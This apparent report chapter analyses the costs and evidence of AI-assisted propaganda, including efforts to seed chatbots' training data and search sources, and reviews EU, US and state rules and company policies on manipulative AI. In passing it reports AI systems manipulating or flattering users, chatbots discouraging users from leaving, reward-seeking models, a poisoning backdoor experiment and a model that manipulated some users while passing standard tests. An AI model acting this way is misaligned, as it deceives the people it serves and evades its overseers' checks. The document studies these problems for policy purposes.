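*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much money LLMs could save a propagandist. Musser took wages and quotas from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms, where staff earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a post written by hand cost 44 cents.

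A model could write a post for about a cent, but Musser expected most operations to have a person check each draft. In his model, the cost of a usable post is then

cost = (h / a + m) / p

where h is the cost of writing a post by hand, a is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, m is the cost of generating a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. He had no data on how fast propagandists review drafts, so he used studies of programmers, which suggested that a lies between 2 and 10. With a value of 6, and three quarters of drafts usable, the cost is

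(0.44 / 6 + 0.01) / 0.75 = $0.11

In Musser's model, using AI to draft posts saves 33 cents a post, or $3.3 million on 10 million posts. When Musser let the uncertain values vary, the average saving was about $3 million, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, AI saved money once at least a quarter of its drafts were usable.

Models as good as the ones he considered have since become far cheaper, but this barely changes the result. Even if drafts were free, the cost per post would fall only from 11 cents to about 10, because most of it is the reviewer's wages. Better models matter more, because a propagandist who trusts the model enough to post its drafts unread no longer pays those wages. At the 2023 price of a cent each, 10 million posts would then cost $100,000, compared with $4.4 million by hand, and today they would cost less than $100,000.

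These savings are modest for a state. Musser inferred from Twitter's public records that Russian accounts had posted about 5 million tweets between late 2018 and the end of 2021. Saving 33 cents on each would have saved about $1.7 million over three years. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency alone was spending at a rate of $15 million a year. Twitter probably missed many of the posts, so the savings could have been larger, but the model leaves out the cost of running fake accounts and finding an audience.

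AI companies can make propaganda more expensive by banning the accounts of people who produce it. Musser found that this works poorly when there are good open models, because propagandists can switch to one and run it privately. If an open model is 90% as reliable as the company's, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

### How AI-written propaganda compares with the real thing

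Cheaper writing is useful to a propagandist only if it still convinces people. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) compared six articles from real covert campaigns with articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. About 24% of Americans who had read neither version agreed with the articles' main claims. Agreement was 47% among those who read the real propaganda and 44% among those who read GPT-3's version. When people edited the instructions or picked the better drafts, the AI articles were at least as persuasive as the originals.

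The participants had agreed to read an article and gave their opinions straight afterwards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to a headline they scroll past. Real propaganda may also be a low standard for comparison, because nobody had shown that the six original articles influenced many people when they first appeared.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a real operation, the website DCWeekly. The site had ties to Russia and started using AI in 2023, a few months before journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it. The study covered nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change, and the site's output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Dolan (2025) reports that survey respondents found the later articles as persuasive and credible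 as the earlier ones.

The comparison of one site before and after it adopted AI is the best evidence that AI has increased a real propagandist's output without lowering its quality. But it can't rule out other causes, such as extra money or staff, and it doesn't show that readership doubled along with the number of articles.

### GoLaxy's profiles

AI may also help propagandists choose what to say to each person. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company (Axios, *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). The documents describe software that profiles people, including members of the US Congress, and writes messages to suit them. GoLaxy has denied running a network of fake accounts. Public reports don't include a budget for the work or a measurement of how many people it reached.

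Personal profiles may be less useful than they seem, since personal information barely helped chatbots persuade people in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiment. Convincing fake accounts could matter more because they would be harder for platforms to detect. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that tracks disinformation, told Axios that generative AI has lowered costs enough for many more companies to offer such services. More competition would give governments a wider choice, but also give each company more reason to exaggerate its abilities.

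### The Pravda network and chatbots' sources

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. Its budget is unknown. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network almost certainly aims to influence what LLMs tell people. The American Sunlight Project, another research group, calls this "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

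Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers through web searches or training data. The chatbot's maker can block a propaganda site from its searches, but this doesn't help if the model has already been trained on the site's articles. The company may then have to retrain the model to remove their influence completely.

DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These articles are a tiny part of the archive, which adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, but they could matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

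DFRLab expects these articles to skew future models' answers, but it could not test this directly because the training data for the large Llama model it used ended in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. The model could recite a false RT story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the archive had copied at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Even a model that can recite an article may have learned from other sources that the article is false.

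Accounts of LLM grooming, including DFRLab's, cite an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a large model. That experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. Changing a model's answers about the war in Ukraine is probably much harder, because its training data also includes a huge number of other articles about the war.

Propagandists can get chatbots to repeat invented stories more easily, because at first only the propagandist has written about them. In July 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, questioned ten leading chatbots about false stories linked to a Russian operation called Storm-1516. The chatbots repeated the stories about 32% of the time, according to Lawfare, and failed to recognise that sites such as the "Boston Times" were Russian propaganda. The share of everyday answers affected would be far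 lower, because most people never ask about these stories. The chatbots have also changed a great deal since the test.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The budget of Israel's campaign is public because American law requires anyone doing such work for a foreign government to register and file their contracts. Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, began working with Israel's foreign ministry in September 2025 through his company Clock Tower X, according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025). The filing describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. Greatreporter's *What Exactly Is Israel Doing to Influence AI Bot Responses* (2026) reports that the contract also includes websites that deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

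Israel at first agreed to pay $1.5 million a month for four months, but by April 2026 it was paying $4.5 million a month. *Israel funded $46.5M campaign to influence AI responses on Gaza war* (Gökmen, 2026), which summarises a Drop Site News investigation, reports a total of $46.5 million. This is about three times the Internet Research Agency's yearly budget at its 2016 rate, but much of it paid for ordinary campaigning. The contract required at least 50 million advertising views a month, and The Intercept (2026) found that one firm had received just under $5 million for work that included advertising, consulting and polling. The filings don't show how much was spent on influencing chatbots.

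Clock Tower X built ten websites, most of which get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Siasat's *Israel is paying millions to influence what AI tells you about Gaza*. Common Crawl captured pages from them 912 times between January and June 2026. When Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military ties with Israel were good for the United States, the answer was yes, with one of the sites as the top source. Microsoft's Copilot has also cited the network. A handful of tests can't show how often ordinary users get such answers, or whether Perplexity would have given the same answer without these sites.

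Each site states that it distributes its material on behalf of Israel. Chatbots that cite the sites usually omit this, Siasat reports, so their users know less about the source than visitors to the sites do. Herve Letoqueux of Check First, an organisation that tracks disinformation, told Drop Site that the sites' moderate tone could make them effective because chatbots tend to present several sides of a dispute. A chatbot can fairly repeat the sites' argument if it attributes it to the Israeli government, but presenting it as the view of an independent source misleads the user, even if every fact is correct.

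Some Israeli officials seem disappointed with the campaign. ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026), drawing on an investigation by Time, quotes the complaint that "things have only gotten worse". American support for Israel has fallen, but the wars have strongly influenced opinion, and nobody knows how far support would have fallen without the campaign. Israel has also paid another contractor, whose think tank published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). No team could carefully research nearly 14 reports a day, but that output would impress a client who judged the work by the number of reports.

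### What the Social Design Agency tells its funders

Leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that works for Russia's presidential administration, suggest that propagandists can get paid without changing minds. This would weaken the argument that fast feedback makes propaganda more effective, which assumes that their pay depends on changing minds. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, read an earlier set of these files for his Foreign Affairs article "The Lies Russia Tells Itself". In his reading, the agency exaggerated its achievements to its funders and used Western alarm about its work as proof of success. On Lawfare's podcast, he described a feedback loop in which fear of influence operations helps make them a significant threat.

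A newer leak fits this account. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a report on an operation that left pigs' heads outside mosques around Paris. The report ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. After another stunt, someone proudly told a Kremlin official that the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle was writing about them.

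*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the agency counted 86 million views for a false story about flats in Dubai for the Ukrainian president's mother. About 10 million of those came from posts by 19 of the project's own contractors. The agency counted 10.6 million views for another false story, which claimed that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a French villa. Pashinyan won the June 2026 election decisively. The story may have lost him some votes, but view counts don't measure how many.

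The agency's plan for 2026 sets monthly targets for eight projects. According to the translation in *Projects 2026* on Khodorkovsky's blog, the targets for a fake think tank are 230 texts, 500 images and 300 social media posts. The targets for a German imitation of Wikipedia are to edit 100 articles and "train" six AI platforms on them. None of the plan's targets measures changes in opinion.

The SDA has fast feedback. It counts views, and it advertised on Meta's platforms (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, *Influence by Design*, 2025), where advertisers can count clicks. But if officials judge the agency by views, paying someone to share a story helps it as much as convincing a reader does, and is easier. The contractor is in much the same position as Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking models.

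However, Russian officials may want more than changed opinions. According to one message in the newer leak, active campaigns all over the world help maintain Russia's image as a superpower. Other files describe the aim as deepening conflicts within Western countries. For these purposes, alarmed press coverage is partly what the officials are paying for, and a list of articles is a reasonable way to measure it. James Pamment, a researcher at Lund University who has studied the agency, told Laine and colleagues that the documents show reckless escalation. The vandalism was real, whatever its effect on opinion, but the operatives didn't need AI to carry it out.

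### Operations that AI companies found in 2026

AI companies learn about some operations because propagandists type their plans into chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. By late November 2025, no video that investigators found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

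The same user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on many other operations. The reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province. They also mentioned Chinese open models that the operators ran themselves, as Musser's analysis would predict. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

In a Russian case from the same report, OpenAI concludes that the size of an account's following probably mattered more to a post's success than the AI-written text. Someone linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets in one go, and different accounts posted six of them. A tweet posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. The user also drafted plans for interference in Africa, the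 most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had carried them out.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake research institute with an invented index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the institute. Of 36 articles investigators checked on its website, 34 were copies of other people's work. Most posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI also found a China-linked campaign against American data centres, but no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

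These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and the most skilful propagandists may avoid ChatGPT or hide their purpose better. An operation that gets few views can still do serious harm. The Chinese user described harassing dissidents with fake obituaries and thousands of false complaints meant to get their accounts closed. Such an operation can succeed without persuading anyone, and some dissidents reportedly posted less or gave up.

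### More posts or more influence

Musser's figures and the Chinese unit's results allow a rough estimate of what AI adds. Writing 50,000 posts by hand at 44 cents each would cost about $22,000, or nearly $150 for each post that spread. With AI, at 11 cents each, the same money would buy about 200,000 posts. If 0.3% of those also spread, the unit would have about 600 successes instead of 150. But it would need four times the audience to keep up that rate, which cheaper writing doesn't provide. If it sent the extra posts to the same few followers, it would gain little, but it could still truthfully report that its output had quadrupled.

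Some government offices may have little incentive to use AI. Musser notes that a department whose importance depends on its number of staff may not want to replace them with AI. A private contractor with a fixed fee and a monthly target for articles has a much stronger incentive, because it keeps whatever it saves. In either case, AI would improve real influence only if someone used it to test what changes people's minds and the people paying for the work rewarded the results.

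Posting in volume is useful in itself when the aim is to harass someone or bury a conversation in irrelevant posts. Musser thought that even 2023 models could produce such distracting posts without human reviewers. AI could also help governments write in languages their own writers know poorly, although the people behind the fake institute still described one of their Telegram channels in barely intelligible English.

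Influencing the sources chatbots use may offer a better return than running fake accounts, because chatbots already have the audience that fake accounts lack. A contractor can also check within seconds whether a chatbot cites its website, which is much faster than running an opinion poll. But citations are another proxy, so a client who pays for them may get plenty without any change in public opinion. AI companies can also block a site once they recognise it as propaganda, though a NewsGuard analyst told Drop Site, according to Siasat, that "it's harder to put guardrails around opinion." Clock Tower X's sites are therefore harder to block than the Pravda network's fabrications, because they rely more on opinions and disputed claims.

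## Laws and company rules against manipulative AI

Laws and written company policies can restrict AI manipulation in several ways. Suppose a lender uses a chatbot to sell loans. A content rule could forbid the chatbot from falsely claiming that an offer ends tonight. A targeting rule could stop the lender from singling out people who have just missed a payment, and a disclosure rule could require it to tell borrowers who is paying for the advice. A rule about the training signal could forbid the developer from rewarding the model for each loan it sells.

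Nearly all the rules now in force cover content, targeting or disclosure. They still let the developer reward the model for selling loans, and they change what the model learns only if breaking them costs more than it earns.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some manipulative systems. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies only if a case meets all of its conditions. Suppose a chatbot recommends a €180 tent because the maker pays for the recommendation, and doesn't mention the payment or a €100 tent that would suit the user just as well.

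| Condition | Does the tent recommendation meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably. The user can read every word, so nothing is subliminal, but hiding the payment is deceptive |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Arguably, since the user doesn't know that the advice is paid for |
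| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Likely for some users, but hard to prove for any one of them |
| The decision causes significant harm to that person, someone else or a group, or is reasonably likely to | No. The user has lost €80 and owns a good tent |

The significant-harm requirement excludes most ordinary advertising from the ban. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot changed the choice of about one shopper in three, but few people would call an unwanted e-book a significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are also not in themselves manipulation.

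A payday loan for someone already in financial trouble might well count as significant harm. A related ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation, could also apply. It is less clear whether the harm is significant when many people each lose a little. If a platform sold a million of the tents, its users would lose €80 million in total, and a regulator could argue that this is significant harm to a group.

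The Commission, the EU's executive, read the word "purposefully" broadly in guidelines it published in February 2025. Under the guidelines, the ban may cover a system that learned manipulative techniques by itself, for instance by gaming human feedback. If courts agree, a company couldn't escape the ban just by showing that nobody ordered the manipulation.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission noted in a review of the Act that the rules for enforcing the ban would apply only from 2 August 2026, and that countries were still choosing the authorities responsible. No authority appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a) in the four months since then. That is too short a time to judge the ban, though companies have so far had little reason to fear it.

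Older consumer law better fits the case of a chatbot that recommends a tent because its owner is paid for it. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already forbids hidden advertising, whether or not it causes significant harm. The owner would have to disclose the payment, but the chatbot could keep recommending the tent.

### Political advertising in the EU

Since 10 October 2025, the EU has applied stricter rules to political ads. Each ad must carry a label and a notice showing who paid, how much, and which election or law it concerns. Online advertisers can use personal data to choose an audience only if people provided the data themselves and separately agreed to its use for political ads. They can't build profiles from sensitive data such as religion, health or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy ads about an election in the three months before it.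 Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Google objected that the definition of a political ad was too broad for it to identify such ads reliably, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Political ads are a small part of either company's income, so ending these sales was probably cheaper than complying.

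The rules changed the incentives, though not quite as intended. Honest campaigns and charities lost a cheap way to reach people, as did dishonest ones. Parties can still post for free, but a free post's reach depends heavily on how people react to it, which may favour the kind of divisive material that was profitable for the troll farms in Barnes's account.

Limits on targeting also address a weaker source of AI's persuasive power. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiment, personal information made a chatbot only slightly more persuasive, while conversation itself increased persuasion far more. A party's own chatbot would probably count as political advertising and need a label, but it could still argue at length with any voter willing to talk.

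### American law on deception and paid answers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. A false promise of free delivery is deceptive whether a person or AdLlama wrote it, and a hidden payment for a recommendation probably is too. The law is much harder to apply to a chatbot that describes a sponsored book warmly and its rivals in dull but accurate sentences.

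The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first breach of this broad ban, so trying a doubtful practice may cost little. The agency has also become quieter about chatbots. In 2023 it warned that companies could exploit people's emotional dependence on chatbots, for example by making an ad look like a friend's recommendation. It had deleted the warning by January 2026, when Senator Markey's office cited it in a letter to technology companies.

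The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to disclose when a commercial deal influenced an answer from a chatbot or AI search tool, even if the deal only led it to leave out a competitor. The bill covers tools with more than 50,000 monthly users. The duty would also apply if a third party had paid for the model's instructions, sources or training data. Companies would have to keep an up-to-date register of such deals, and couldn't tell a chatbot to deny them when a user asks. *Magaziner Introduces Bill* (2026), from Representative Magaziner's office, dates the bill to 25 August and lists two consumer groups that support it.

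Anyone harmed could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the amount if the company broke the law knowingly. The bookshop experiment allows a rough estimate of how this would affect profits. Active persuasion raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with just listing the book first. If the seller earns $1 on each sponsored book, persuasion brings in about 34 cents more per shopper, and $1,000 in damages would cancel that gain if about one shopper in 2,900 sued and won.

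The bill would make it unprofitable to hide the payment, but the seller could avoid the damages by disclosing it with a label. Steering the customer would still be profitable, because labels did little to reduce the effect, so the seller would keep more than four fifths of the gain.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover a company that trained its own chatbot on data about which answers lead to ad clicks, since no outsider would have supplied the data. One finding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute as modified again* (2026), a draft of a bill to protect young chatbot users, is that chatbot ads may steer people towards products through the way the model was trained. However, companies don't have to obey a bill's findings, which only explain why lawmakers want the law.

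### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI, remind minors of this regularly, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report to the state every year. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

Lawmakers removed the part of the bill that came closest to addressing companies' incentive to keep users engaged. Earlier versions would have banned reward systems such as unlockable content and personalised reminders, which can encourage addictive use, according to The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots*. The final version would probably allow a chatbot to respond to a goodbye by hinting at a secret, as several apps did in De Freitas and colleagues' tests.

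New York went further with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and protects users under 18. The law bars chatbots from flattering them, claiming to have feelings, asking unprompted emotional questions, or using personal matters from earlier conversations. It also bars chatbots from optimising engagement in ways that override their safety guardrails, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*.

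The limit on engagement is unusual because it covers what a company optimises for, not just what its chatbot writes. But it is narrow, because a company could still train a chatbot to keep teenagers talking as long as this did not compromise any safety guardrail.

The law's penalties could matter more than its wording. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that fines can reach $25,000 per violation, and that courts can order a company to delete unlawfully collected data along with any AI model trained on it. A large company could easily afford many such fines, but losing a model might cost it far more than it gained from the data.

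Companies must apply the New York rules to every user until they confirm that the user is an adult. If OpenAI had confirmed that he was an adult, this law would therefore not have protected the accountant whom ChatGPT told that he was living in a simulation.

In September 2026, California passed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer-protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills during the year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In Congress, the proposed CHATBOT Act would ban targeted advertising to minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate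 Introduces Bills Targeting Kids’ AI Safety and Literacy* (2026).

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a law that would apply directly in every EU country. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the old rules predate personalised services, influencer marketing and businesses built on holding people's attention. The Commission estimates that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative marketing, which costs consumers €10.3 billion a year (TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*).

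The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban "dark patterns", which are online designs that deceive or manipulate people. It lists ten examples that would always be illegal, including false claims that a product is about to sell out, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

The Digital Fairness Act would let people choose whether an AI agent that can buy things for them must ask before every purchase, only some purchases or none. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask every time, whatever the user had chosen. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification.

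The rule would give agents funded by subscriptions an advantage over those funded by commissions, because an agent that reorders washing powder without interrupting the user is more convenient than one that keeps stopping to mention a commission. The rule would apply to a product such as OpenAI's Dots if OpenAI sold places among its suggestions. It apparently wouldn't cover a chatbot that only recommends a tent and leaves the user to buy it, because that chatbot can't make a contract.

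The proposal is less strict about addictive design. Companies would have to let people switch off certain features, including persistent prompts to keep talking to a chatbot. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, said it was a "historic mistake" to offer only an opt-out, and the Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until users ask for them (The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of a digital rights group but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users.

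*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If those incentives remain, a company has reason to make the off switch for a manipulative feature hard to find, because the switch costs it money only when people use it. Under an off-by-default rule, the company would have to persuade people that the feature was worth having.

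The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the text, and have set no timetable. The rules would apply a year after the law entered into force, so they could not apply before late 2027 even if everyone agreed at once. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see valuable ideas in the proposal but think parts need clearer or stronger wording.

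### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking dangerous abilities in new models. The original 2023 version listed persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025.

Under the revised policy, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be sudden or irreversible. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning with its products, and its investigations of influence operations.

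The decision is defensible under those criteria, because the persuasive effects measured so far mostly fade within months and nobody has shown that a chatbot could persuade a country into a sudden catastrophe. But harm from persuasion may well be gradual and spread over many people, so a policy built around sudden disasters will tend to miss it. OpenAI published the revision nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Keeping persuasion on the list probably wouldn't have stopped that release, because the old tests measured how well a model could change people's minds, not how sycophantic it was.

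Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. DeepMind called the threshold exploratory and found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. Because the threshold concerns misuse, it is a poor fit for a chatbot that learns to flatter users from their ratings.

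European rules reduce the difference between the companies. OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that developers should assess.

### DeepMind's manipulation test

Nine studies that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026 show how a company can test for manipulation and why the results are hard to turn into a rule. Some participants read cards instead of talking to Gemini 3 Pro. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what talking to the AI adds to reading slanted text. When the researchers didn't instruct the model to use manipulative tactics, they still gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

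Participants gave their opinion before and after, then made two decisions with apparently real consequences. In the finance studies, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could later stake a small bonus on their choice. The researchers measured four outcomes for each topic: whether participants' existing opinion grew stronger, whether it reversed, whether they agreed to take some action, and whether they gave up or risked money.

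| Subject | AI compared with cards | Effect of instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective on three of the four measures | No significant difference |
| Finance | More effective on three of the four measures | Strengthened opinions more often |
| Health supplements | More effective at reversing opinions, but only with the instructions; less effective at strengthening them without | Reversed opinions more often |

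An AI judge searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. A developer could therefore deploy a model with a persuasive goal, tell it not to deceive anyone, and still get some manipulation.

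Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of opinion, and disparaging other groups with larger ones. These correlations may not be causal. Stubborn participants may have provoked more appeals to fear, which would make fear look less effective than it was.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that passes a test on British attitudes to public policy could still be manipulative when it gives financial advice in India.

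DeepMind tested its own model, and the stakes were small or invented. The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so they looked for minor effects that might indicate it. This leaves a gap between the research and the AI Act, whose ban depends on the kind of harm that such experiments have to avoid.

### Vague definitions and hidden training signals

Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, and lawmakers haven't settled the question. New York's law forbids flattery and sycophancy towards minors but defines neither. A cautious company might therefore stop its chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that a good essay is excellent, even though that is accurate feedback. Tech:NYC, an industry group, criticised the law's vague language, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum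 told the Associated Press that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

Vague bans can suppress honest speech because companies can be fined for allowing too much speech but usually not for blocking too much. American courts also protect political opinions more strongly than advertising. A rule against false product claims is therefore much safer from legal challenge than a rule against chatbots that argue too persuasively for a candidate.

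Rules about training avoid some of these problems, since a ban on rewarding the model for ad clicks is far easier to define than a ban on manipulation. But they are harder to check, because two chatbots can give nearly identical answers even if one developer rewarded clicks and the other rewarded accuracy. An outside auditor who only asks the chatbot questions may miss the worst behaviour. When Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate 2% of its users, it scored the same as the original model on standard tests.

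Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order changes, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). According to William Fry, the Digital Fairness Act would also let courts and authorities order companies to disclose how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets.

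A regulator may need more than access to the finished model. Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking using versions of o3 from different stages of its training. A regulator could repeat that test only if the company had kept the earlier versions and handed them over. Records of what the company rewarded and which A/B tests it acted on would be easier to inspect and probably more revealing.

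### Proposals to change what pays

Some proposals would change companies' incentives directly. The simplest is to let people pay to avoid ads. The company then has no reason to favour advertisers in its answers to subscribers who see no ads, but it still wants them to keep subscribing. Character.AI earned most of its early income from subscriptions, and its chatbots still tried to stop people from leaving.

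Paying for privacy also becomes more expensive as ads earn more per user. At the August 2026 rate, replacing OpenAI's ad revenue would cost less than $1 a year per weekly user. If that revenue reached OpenAI's target of $100 billion with the same 1.2 billion users, replacing it would cost about $83 a year each. Most people would keep the ads, and those most willing to pay are likely to be fairly well off, which also makes them valuable to advertisers.

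Another proposal is to judge chatbots by what users think weeks later. Anderson and colleagues want developers to aim for long-term well-being, and OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A large company could feasibly collect the data. If it asked people a month later whether they regretted following the chatbot's advice, about 14,400 answers for each version would be enough to detect a rise in regret from 10% to 11%, by the sample-size rule for A/B tests.

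An average can still hide serious harm. If regret rises from 10% to 40% among a vulnerable 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall figure rises by only 0.6 percentage points, which that survey would probably miss. Some people who were harmed might also not regret anything, especially if the chatbot had flattered them.

A duty of loyalty would work more like the rules that require doctors and lawyers to put a client's interests ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has long argued that companies holding people's personal information should owe them a similar duty. A company with this duty would have to let its chatbot mention the €100 tent even if the maker of the other tent was paying the company. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users when the business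 depends on advertising.

Disloyalty would also be hard to prove, because a court would have to decide what the best advice was. The Digital Fairness Act's rule for agents avoids this problem because it depends on whether money changed hands, which a regulator can check in the accounts. The rule could be extended to chatbots that only recommend products, but it would not cover a chatbot that flatters people to keep them subscribed, since no third party pays for that.

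Taxes on digital advertising would reduce the reward for all of it at once. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50% tax on a company's digital ad revenue above $500 million a year. What a tax would do depends on what the company is choosing between. If R is the ad revenue from a choice, C is its cost and t is the tax rate, the company's profit is

(1 − t)R − C

A tax on ad revenue would not make honest ads pay better than misleading ones. Suppose an honest ad earns a platform 4 cents and a misleading one 6 cents, at the same cost. A 50% tax cuts these to 2 cents and 3 cents, so the misleading ad still earns more. The tax does affect how much advertising a company seeks. If ten more minutes of chat bring in 3 cents from ads and cost 2 cents in computing, the company gains a cent by keeping the user talking. After the tax, it loses half a cent. A high enough tax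 would therefore discourage companies from prolonging conversations to show more ads, and would make subscriptions relatively more attractive.
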